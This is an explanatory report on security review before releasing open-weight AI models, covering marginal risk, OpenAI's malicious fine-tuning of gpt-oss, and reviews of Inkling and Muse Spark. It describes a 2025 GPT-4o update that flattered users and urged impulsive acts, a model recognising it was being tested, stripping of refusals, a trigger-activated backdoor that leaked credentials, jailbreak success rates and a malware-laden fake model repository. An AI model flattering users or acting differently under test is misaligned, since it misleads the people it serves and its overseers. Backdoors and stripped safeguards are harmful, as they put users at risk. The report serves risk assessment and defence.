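# Security review before the release of open-weight AI models, and the dispute over concentrated power

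## What it means to publish a model's weights, and what a review must decide

A large AI model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model, which is then called closed. Others post the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Pre-release review consists of testing the model and deciding whether to post its weights.

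The files can be very large. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips to run, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download it don't own hardware that could run it, but they can rent the machines. Smaller models fit on a single chip.

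Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen and usually much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, or a language community might adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Developers also fine-tune their own models, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. These trained refusals are a safeguard contained in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. The download does not include safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs and monitoring of customers' accounts for signs of abuse.

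The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, no outsider can use the model. The next levels are chatbots, paid connections that let other companies' software send requests to the model, and services that let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. All of these count as closed. Beyond them, the weights can be downloaded, and at the open end the developer releases the weights, training data and code without restrictions on use.

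A model is fully open source only if an outsider could in principle study how the developer made it and make it again. The press often uses "open source" for any downloadable model, but few meet that standard. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, trained a fully open model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

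The most important step for safety is making the weights downloadable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats it as the dividing line because afterward the developer can no longer change the filters, cut off a user or shut the system down.

### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can check who its customers are and look for patterns of abuse. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When someone runs a downloaded model on private hardware, the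 developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to ban.

Flaws are also harder to fix in an open-weight model. A correction to a closed model reaches every user as soon as the developer installs it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it. Many will have built the old version into their own products, which keep its flaws. The developer also can't choose who gets access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one release makes the model available to everyone at once, from casual users to organisations with resources close to the developer's own.

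Withdrawing a model after its weights are published mostly fails, because people who have downloaded it can post it again. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model named WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and reposted it elsewhere, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* describes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still lists withdrawal among the useful measures, since it slows the spread. A missing download page will stop many casual users, but not anyone determined enough to look for another copy.

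People routinely remove the refusals from open-weight models, and can do so quickly and cheaply. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a search term for versions without refusals. Once one capable team has stripped a model and posted the result, everyone else can download it. Anyone who runs the model can also leave off external filters. Researchers are working on tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive deliberate attempts to remove them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, expect such work to make removal onerous at best. A reviewer therefore has to assume that somebody will use the model without its refusals.

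Closed models have weaknesses too. Users trick them into answering requests they should refuse, and a thief could steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. But when a closed model goes wrong, the developer can usually still try to fix the problem.

### Why the decision falls before release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and users returned to an earlier version. The rollback could not undo any harm the update had already done, but it prevented more.

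Casper and colleagues compare this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August of the same year. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found a comparable flaw in it a week after launch, OpenAI could have published a warning and a better version, and asked hosting sites to remove the old one. But copies already downloaded would have kept working unchanged, and OpenAI would not have known where they were.

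A developer can't undo the publication of a model's weights, but if it waits, it can still publish them later. Waiting isn't always right, because it deprives researchers and companies of the model in the meantime, and another developer may publish something equivalent. But open-weight developers can't rely on the software industry's usual practice of launching, watching and patching to the same extent. They have to find before release the problems that a closed developer might find and fix in the first month, or release the model without knowing about them. Staged release gives them some of that opportunity to learn. The developer first offers the model as a monitored service, then publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

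Publishing a model's weights also changes what a reviewer should examine. Tse and colleagues argue that a review should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it after fine-tuning, and much less by how it behaves on the day of release. Some of them work at Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes weights. They would set the level of ability that triggers concern lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because closed models have other layers of protection.

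### Three questions under one name

People use "security review" for at least three different inquiries, and a model can come through one of them well and another badly.

**How dangerous is the model in itself?** The reviewer assesses what a person could do with the model once its refusals are removed, in the areas where the harm could be most serious, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. A high score on a virology exam is evidence that the model has knowledge, but not that the knowledge would help anyone cause harm. Reviewers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools that person already has. The result depends heavily on which tools are used for the comparison.

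A review must decide how much danger the release adds, which is called marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices can complete some hazardous task with textbooks and a search engine, 28 in 100 can do it with open-weight models already in circulation, and 30 in 100 can do it with the new model. The new model gives an uplift of 20 percentage points over textbooks and a search engine, but only 2 over the models anyone can already download. A reviewer assessing marginal risk starts from the 2 rather than the 20, and then has to work out what it means for a whole society, given how many people would try the task, how much damage they could do, and how good the defences are.

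Tse and colleagues want the effort of a review to follow this comparison. A model more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and a model far behind them would get a light check. This is sensible, since there is little point in withholding what everybody has, but it has two weaknesses. First, a comparison with closed models can understate the added danger, because a closed model may be just as knowledgeable as the new open one but far less useful to a criminal, since its provider monitors its use. Second, small increases in risk add up. Ten releases that each add 2 points add 20 in total, though each review may have found little to object to. Both Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn of this.

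A review must decide whether the file is sound and unaltered, which has little to do with how capable the model is. In the spring of 2026, somebody copied the description of Privacy Filter, an open-weight OpenAI model that removes personal details from text, and posted it on Hugging Face under a similar name, along with a program that stole data from Windows computers. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the fake reached first place on the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the count. Testing the genuine model could not have protected people who downloaded the fake.

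An altered model can also be hard to recognise from its behaviour. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model gave away a project's login credentials when it met a certain trigger, and the researchers thought that almost no ordinary security tool would notice. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance for businesses from Microsoft and NVIDIA: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The two companies recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a downloader confirm that a file matches the one the developer published. Whoever downloads the file must check the signature every time. A signature can't show that the developer's own training was clean, and outsiders seldom see the training data. The dispute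 over whether to publish weights at all is mostly about how dangerous the model is and how much of that danger is new.

### Where open weights stand in late 2026

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. On the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Chinese companies also built seven of the eight open-weight models that Mozilla counted among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models. The lag behind closed models may grow, because American limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) are making work harder for Chinese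 laboratories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. For now, open-weight models tend to gain a closed model's new abilities within months, and each such release changes the baseline for judging the next model's marginal risk.

### Two fears

One fear is that a model will turn out, after its weights are published, to help people make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Nobody could withdraw it, and it would remain available in every country with an internet connection. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all countries have an interest in managing, wherever the developer is based.

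The other fear is that a few companies will control access to AI. If capable models are available only through those companies' services, the companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and a government with power over the companies can make those decisions for them. By August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which warns against leaving "critical technology in the hands of a few providers". Many of the signatories sell chips, computing time or applications, and their businesses benefit from freely available models. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban, partly because they expect scrutiny by many outsiders to make models safer. Anthropic, which sells access to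 closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought openness was at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

A person can hold both fears. Tse and colleagues consider the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories one of the main benefits of open weights, but in the same framework they would suspend the release of any model that crosses their red lines.

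## How reviewers test a model whose safeguards can be removed

When Google and Meta published the weights of earlier models, they estimated the possible harm mainly by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. That rate applies only to the model as released, and a determined attacker will modify the model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company built the most dangerous versions of it that they could and tested those. They describe this method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

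The reviewer first chooses which harms and what kind of attacker to consider, then measures what the model can do, removes its refusals, and trains it as a worst-case attacker might. The reviewer then asks outsiders to check the work, compares the result with models people can already download, and decides whether the model should be released. The gpt-oss study included all of these steps, and proposals from 2026 would change several of them.

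### Choosing the harm and the attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks AI models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI calls the level that triggers concern in each area "High". Wallace and colleagues left out AI research because gpt-oss was far below High in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, toward creating a known biological threat.

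The team then assumed that an attacker altering the model would have machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The exercise would have little point without that limit, because an attacker who could build such a model would have little need to download one.

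In this scenario, an expert team alters the model and a novice may then use it. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer. They consider what passes between these groups more important than any one group. A reviewer can therefore assume that highly skilled people altered the model and still ask how much it would help a novice.

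Developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the safety policies that 12 developers had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic describes a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million attacking critical infrastructure. Other developers write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. Most of the policies come from companies that keep their best models closed. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish weights, have disclosed little about the attackers they consider.

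Zhang proposes that reviewers fill in a profile of the attacker before running any test. The profile has six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing service | Extends what the field thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery of the subject |
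| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities, sustained over time |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

The attributes are separate because they don't always rise together. A small extremist cell may have almost no money but plenty of knowledge and time, and a label such as "low-resource" would hide that. Zhang compares the profile to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder for them to change the question after seeing the results.

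The gpt-oss attacker fits this scheme only partly. The ability to retrain a model's weights puts an attacker in the second-highest tier for technical sophistication, and a budget between $1 million and $10 million puts them in the second-highest tier for money. But Wallace and colleagues don't specify how many people the attacker has or how long they will work, and not knowing the time affects how to read the paper's cybersecurity results.

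### Measuring what the model can do

Zhang distinguishes three ways of testing for dangerous ability. In automated tests, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and software marks the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful output from the model. In a human uplift trial, some participants get the model and others don't, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do.

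The uplift trial comes closest to measuring what a reviewer wants to know. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only an internet search. But the participants were answering questions, not working in a laboratory, and the result of such a trial depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get.

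The gpt-oss review used mostly automated tests. For biology, Wallace and colleagues chose four:

- Long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. They drew these up with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.
- Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, meaning things that people learn in a laboratory or from colleagues and seldom write down.
- ProtocolQA, in which the model has to explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure.
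- TroubleshootingBench, a new test of the same kind. Scientists wrote it from procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online.

Except for the Gryphon questions, the test questions are mostly harmless stand-ins. A question about why a routine experiment failed contains nothing dangerous, but novices tend to get stuck when experiments fail, so a model that answers well might help them continue. To interpret the scores, OpenAI also gave tests to human experts. For example, twelve scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold for concern.

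The team tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They also used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to plan an attack and carry out several steps in sequence. These networks are more realistic than the challenges but still much simpler than a real company's systems. Wallace and colleagues treated failure on these tests as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for an autonomous attack, but they did not treat success as proof that it had reached High.

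### Training for the worst case

The team first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests through further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some kinds of answer over others. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a difficult science exam.

Reviewers have to take this step before they judge a model's ability, as the Gryphon questions illustrate. The published gpt-oss scored zero on them because it declined to answer, so the score did not show that it lacked the knowledge. After the full malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

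In the second alteration, the team tried to make the model better at harmful work. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and taught it to search the web while reasoning. They added practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at that task. For cybersecurity, they trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, held back the professional-level ones for the final test, and blocked websites that contained the answers.

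They also tried to improve the cybersecurity model without reinforcement learning, by training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and by letting it choose among several possible next moves. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Retrying could add more. The team normally reported the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed, and estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might well be able to make that many attempts, but anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network would find it hard. The right number of attempts to test depends on the attacker's patience and money, and Zhang wants reviewers to write down assumptions of this sort in advance.

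Tse and colleagues would widen this part of the review. In their framework, the developer releases a family of possible models, because outsiders can fine-tune the weights, edit them directly, compress them, merge them with another model's or train a new model on the original model's outputs. The gpt-oss team tested three members of that family: a version without refusals, one trained for biology and one trained for cybersecurity. Since nobody can test every member, the reviewer has to look for the most dangerous ones an outsider could plausibly make. An auditor doing the same needs full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. Tests that only query the published version give a lower bound on how badly some member of the family might behave.

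Some modified versions of a model will come from people who mean no harm. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A biology company might also greatly improve a model for its own research and publish the result. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was one of the outside reviewers of the gpt-oss work, raised this example, although OpenAI had not asked it to consider that case.

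Tse and colleagues also recommend that, before training, a developer estimate how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards than with them, since that gap tends to widen as models get larger. They say the developer should retest the affected parts after any material change in the training data, the training methods, the tools the model can use or the manner of release, even if an earlier version passed.

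### What the altered gpt-oss could do

Wallace and colleagues compared their altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High in both areas. If the altered gpt-oss performed below o3, it was presumably below High too. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model. They also compared the biology model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

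| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon questions | Above (about 20%) | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Below (54%) | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
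| TroubleshootingBench | Below (36.4%) | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | No overall figure | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional capture-the-flag | No human baseline | 3 points below | No comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | No human baseline | Both scored 0% | No comparison |

The one-point lead on tacit knowledge means little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description that accompanied the release, ranks o3 first on the same test. The team had run its study on a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, and several of the tests have margins of error wider than a point. In the same row, the altered model did better than most individual scientists with doctorates but worse than the answers those scientists gave most often as a group, so the comparison with experts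 depends on which baseline is used.

Cybersecurity training made little difference. Removing refusals and adding web search accounted for most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and in 74% of cases the altered version did not try to use its browser. Browsing produced something useful in only 4% of cases. When the altered version failed, it tended to misjudge time limits, misuse its tools or abandon a promising approach too soon. These weaknesses affect any long task, so more hacking practice was unlikely to fix them, although a generally better model might not have them.

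OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss's original training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount, and found no sign that the cut had made gpt-oss worse at biology.

They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them, and that its cybersecurity abilities were well below High.

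### Bringing in outsiders

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11. SecureBio also ran its own tests, including manual red-teaming, and found the altered gpt-oss less reliable than o3.

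The reviewers' feedback led OpenAI to replace a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated what models could do, run the models again, and add practice at debugging procedures to the malicious training. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations fully implemented.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review before publication. Recommendations counted only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

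METR's remaining objection concerned the thresholds that the model was supposed to stay below. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. This matters because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so a model's classification could depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, since no other test provided the same warning. Without the thresholds, outsiders can check how OpenAI obtained the scores, but not whether the scores justify the decision.

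### Comparing with what people can already download

OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight for gpt-oss than in earlier releases because it could not intervene after publication. Zhang credits the idea of marginal risk to 2024 work by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. Under a marginal-risk rule, a developer should withhold a model only if it adds substantially to what people can already do with other models and tools. A developer using an absolute threshold, such as OpenAI's High level, should withhold any model that reaches a fixed level of danger, whatever else is available.

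The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. In an invented example, a test of dangerous biological ability is scored out of 100. Under the absolute rule, a developer withholds any model that scores 60 or more. Under the marginal rule, it withholds any model that beats the best downloadable one by more than 5 points. After malicious fine-tuning, a new model scores 64 and the best downloadable model scores 62, so the developer would withhold the new model under the absolute rule but not under the marginal rule.

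- **Absolute rule:** 64 is above 60, so the developer withholds the model.
- **Marginal rule:** 64 − 62 = 2, which is less than 5, so the developer publishes it.

The marginal rule can also be the stricter of the two. If the best downloadable model scored 30 and the new one 48, the absolute rule would permit the release, but the marginal rule would block it because of the 18-point increase.

In the first case, a supporter of the marginal rule would point out that withholding the model deprives honest users of something valuable, while an attacker can still use a model almost as good. That argument is strong for a single release but much weaker as a policy for every developer, because small increases in risk add up over successive releases. Wallace and colleagues relied heavily on the marginal comparison, but they gave this accumulation of risk as the reason for considering absolute risk as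 well.

The baseline can also change during a review. When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, its main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Alibaba and Moonshot then released the weights of Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which proved competitive with the altered gpt-oss, so the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss fell.

The reviewer also has to test both models the same way. In the invented example, if the reviewer tests the older model only as downloaded and it scores 54, the new model's lead grows from 2 points to 10, and the marginal rule now blocks it. Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to fine-tune the rival models maliciously, and they acknowledged that they had underestimated the worst those models could do. The error probably made gpt-oss seem to add more than it did, so it doesn't undermine their finding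 that the addition was small. A developer eager to publish could make the opposite error by working harder on its rivals' models than on its own.

Comparisons between developers are even harder. If one assumes a lone novice with a weekend and another assumes an expert team with six months, their estimates of added risk use different baselines. Zhang does not expect developers to agree on which attacker to assume, but a shared set of attacker profiles would at least make their disagreement visible.

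### Making the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The model also added little to what was already available, so the absolute and marginal approaches led to the same conclusion, and OpenAI published the weights.

That result was for one model in the summer of 2025, and more capable models than o3 now exist. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model from 2026, scored about 54% on a virology troubleshooting test in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.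 These may not be the challenges that the gpt-oss team used.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that small open-weight models might eventually reach that level if progress continued. Since open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within a year, a reviewer can't assume that a new model will pass the absolute test as gpt-oss did. The two rules are now more likely to give different results.

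Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, which gives developers options besides publishing or withholding. A green model can be released in full, provided that its risk remains broadly acceptable even if someone removes its refusals or trains it for malicious use. A yellow model calls for a restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers or through a hosted service while the review continues. A red model stays unpublished pending another evaluation. Open-weight models differ most from closed ones in the yellow zone, because developers of closed models can manage a moderate risk with filters and account checks.

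They would place a model in a zone by weighing its abilities, who might use it and where, and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, whether a model is tolerable might depend on whether companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. This approach is reasonable but hard to apply to a file that anyone in the world can download, because defences vary greatly between countries and the developer can't limit the release to countries with strong ones.

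## What developers have done before publishing weights

Developers largely decide for themselves how much of this testing to do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that no shared standard guides developers, so outsiders have to take a developer's word that a model is safe to publish. How much a developer discloses therefore matters almost as much as which tests it ran, and developers differ widely on both.

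### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing, and it published the weights in August. By then it had carried out the malicious fine-tuning described in the previous section, and even the most dangerous versions it could build stayed below its High level. OpenAI also published a model card and the study by Wallace and colleagues, with scores for the altered models, rival models and, on some tests, human experts. METR published its own account of the outside review.

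A delay can help the case for release even if the developer does nothing with the time. Rivals published strong models while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, so its marginal risk would have fallen even without the tests. A postponement is good evidence of care only if the developer used it to run tests and a bad result could have stopped the release.

Özcan and colleagues fault OpenAI for measuring against a baseline that keeps changing, relying on an internal framework, and deciding without outside oversight. The last criticism is partly unfair because outside reviewers examined the method, though they had no say in whether OpenAI published the weights.

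People have since posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals. The reviewers assumed somebody would do this, so it doesn't count against their review. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes to manage the risk one developer at a time. They may have tested the models without publishing the results.

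### Thinking Machines compares Inkling with what is already available

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's American AI company, released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026. It has also published a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company reviewed both models.

Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly applied the marginal rule, asking whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also asked whether Inkling could make existing harmful abilities easier to use. Inkling works with images and sound as well as text and is easy to customise, so it might give more people access to a harmful ability without being more capable than its rivals.

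The company's own tests had three parts. The first tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model operates software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Such pairs can show whether a model refuses too little or refuses anything that contains an alarming word. In all three parts, the results for both models were in line with those of other open-weight models.

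Four outside organisations also received early access to Inkling, each to test a different area.

| Tester | Area | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse | Breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Vulnerable users | Harmful responses concerning suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Weapons and cybersecurity | Dangerous abilities that skilled prompting could bring out |
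| Apollo Research | Loss of control | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no ability in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow. When they examined safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models. An attacker can remove the safeguards, but they still matter to everyone who runs the model unmodified. For example, when a teenager asks a homework app about self-harm, the response depends on which of the model's refusals and advice the app's developer left in place.

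Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyberattack tests on them. The fine-tuned versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but from the company's description, it appears less demanding than OpenAI's. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, whereas Thinking Machines describes only training to comply. The extra training made only a modest difference to gpt-oss, but Inkling is a different model, and one of its selling points is how well it can be customised.

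The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas, removing the model's refusals had not revealed much greater ability, and defenders were already dealing with such models. It also favored release because it wants many people to be able to shape AI models and inspect the choices built into them. It accepts that the comparison with available models will become a weaker argument for release as its own models approach the frontier, and it proposes to widen access to riskier models in stages.

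Thinking Machines disclosed what it tested and who helped, which is more than many developers disclose. But the post contains no scores and does not name the comparison models, so readers can't judge how close the results were. "In line with other open-weight models" could mean slightly below the most dangerous one available or slightly above it.

### Meta keeps Muse Spark closed

Meta had published the weights of earlier models but withheld those of Muse Spark, which it launched on 8 April 2026. The same day, it published the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, a more rigorous version of its policy on severe risks, with *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

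Meta's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Meta rates a model "high risk" if its abilities could substantially contribute to any catastrophic scenario listed in the policy. The company may still release such a model if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". This rule is reasonable for closed models, but whether it permits the release of an open-weight model depends on which safeguards Meta counts.

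Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta had tested its scientific knowledge and its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work and help with the steps most likely to hold up someone trying to make a weapon. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, more than twice the human experts' average and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta chose the high rating because it could not rule out a material contribution to making a weapon, though it did not claim to have shown that the model would help anyone build one.

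Muse Spark looked less worrying on cybersecurity. It solved 65.4% of the capture-the-flag challenges in the Cybench set on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta rated the risk moderate or lower for both cybersecurity and loss of control.

To reduce the chemical and biological risk, Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored behaviour over longer periods for signs of a serious threat. With these safeguards in place, the model refused 98.0% of requests in one biological test and 99.4% in a test on chemical agents. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable and released Muse Spark as the model behind its assistant, Meta AI.

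That judgement applied to a service that Meta ran, and would not have applied to published weights. The biological findings alone gave the company a strong reason to keep the model closed, but it had other worries too. Automated attackers that adapted over several turns got past Muse Spark's refusals 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Human testers found a few other ways around the refusals, and Meta blocked most of these in its assistant before launch. Apollo Research also found the model unusually likely to recognise that it was being tested.

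Muse Spark might have fared better in a marginal comparison. Meta also ran its tests of the hardest steps on three open-weight models, which the report's scorecard does not name. The strongest of them scored 56.3 on biological threats, ahead of Muse Spark's 50.0, and matched its 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led clearly only on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. So somebody could already download a model about as helpful as Muse Spark on two of the three sets of tests. A developer that followed only the marginal rule could have used the biology results to argue for publication, but the chemistry results would have weakened its case.

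In July Meta released a more capable version, Muse Spark 1.1, and sold outside developers access so they could connect it to their own software. Before the launch, Meta gave a small group of outside users controlled access. The model's Cybench score rose from 65.4% to 92.9%, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The chemical and biological classification stayed at high. The cybersecurity finding was cautious, because the model was still weak at some harder tasks. On CyScenarioBench, another test of hacking, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, against 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

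Meta also tested a version of the model that had never gone through refusal training, to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. This gives a reviewer much the same information as removing the refusals afterwards. Meta then reduced the risk with safeguards adapted to the service for developers, including analysis of customers' activity over time. It withheld some details of these safeguards to avoid helping people evade them.

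In one test, attempts to get around the model's refusals succeeded 25.2% of the time against the first version of Muse Spark and 0.5% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1. This improvement is little evidence of how safe the model would be if its weights were published, because the attackers in that test could only talk to it.

### Meta promises the weights, then publishes them

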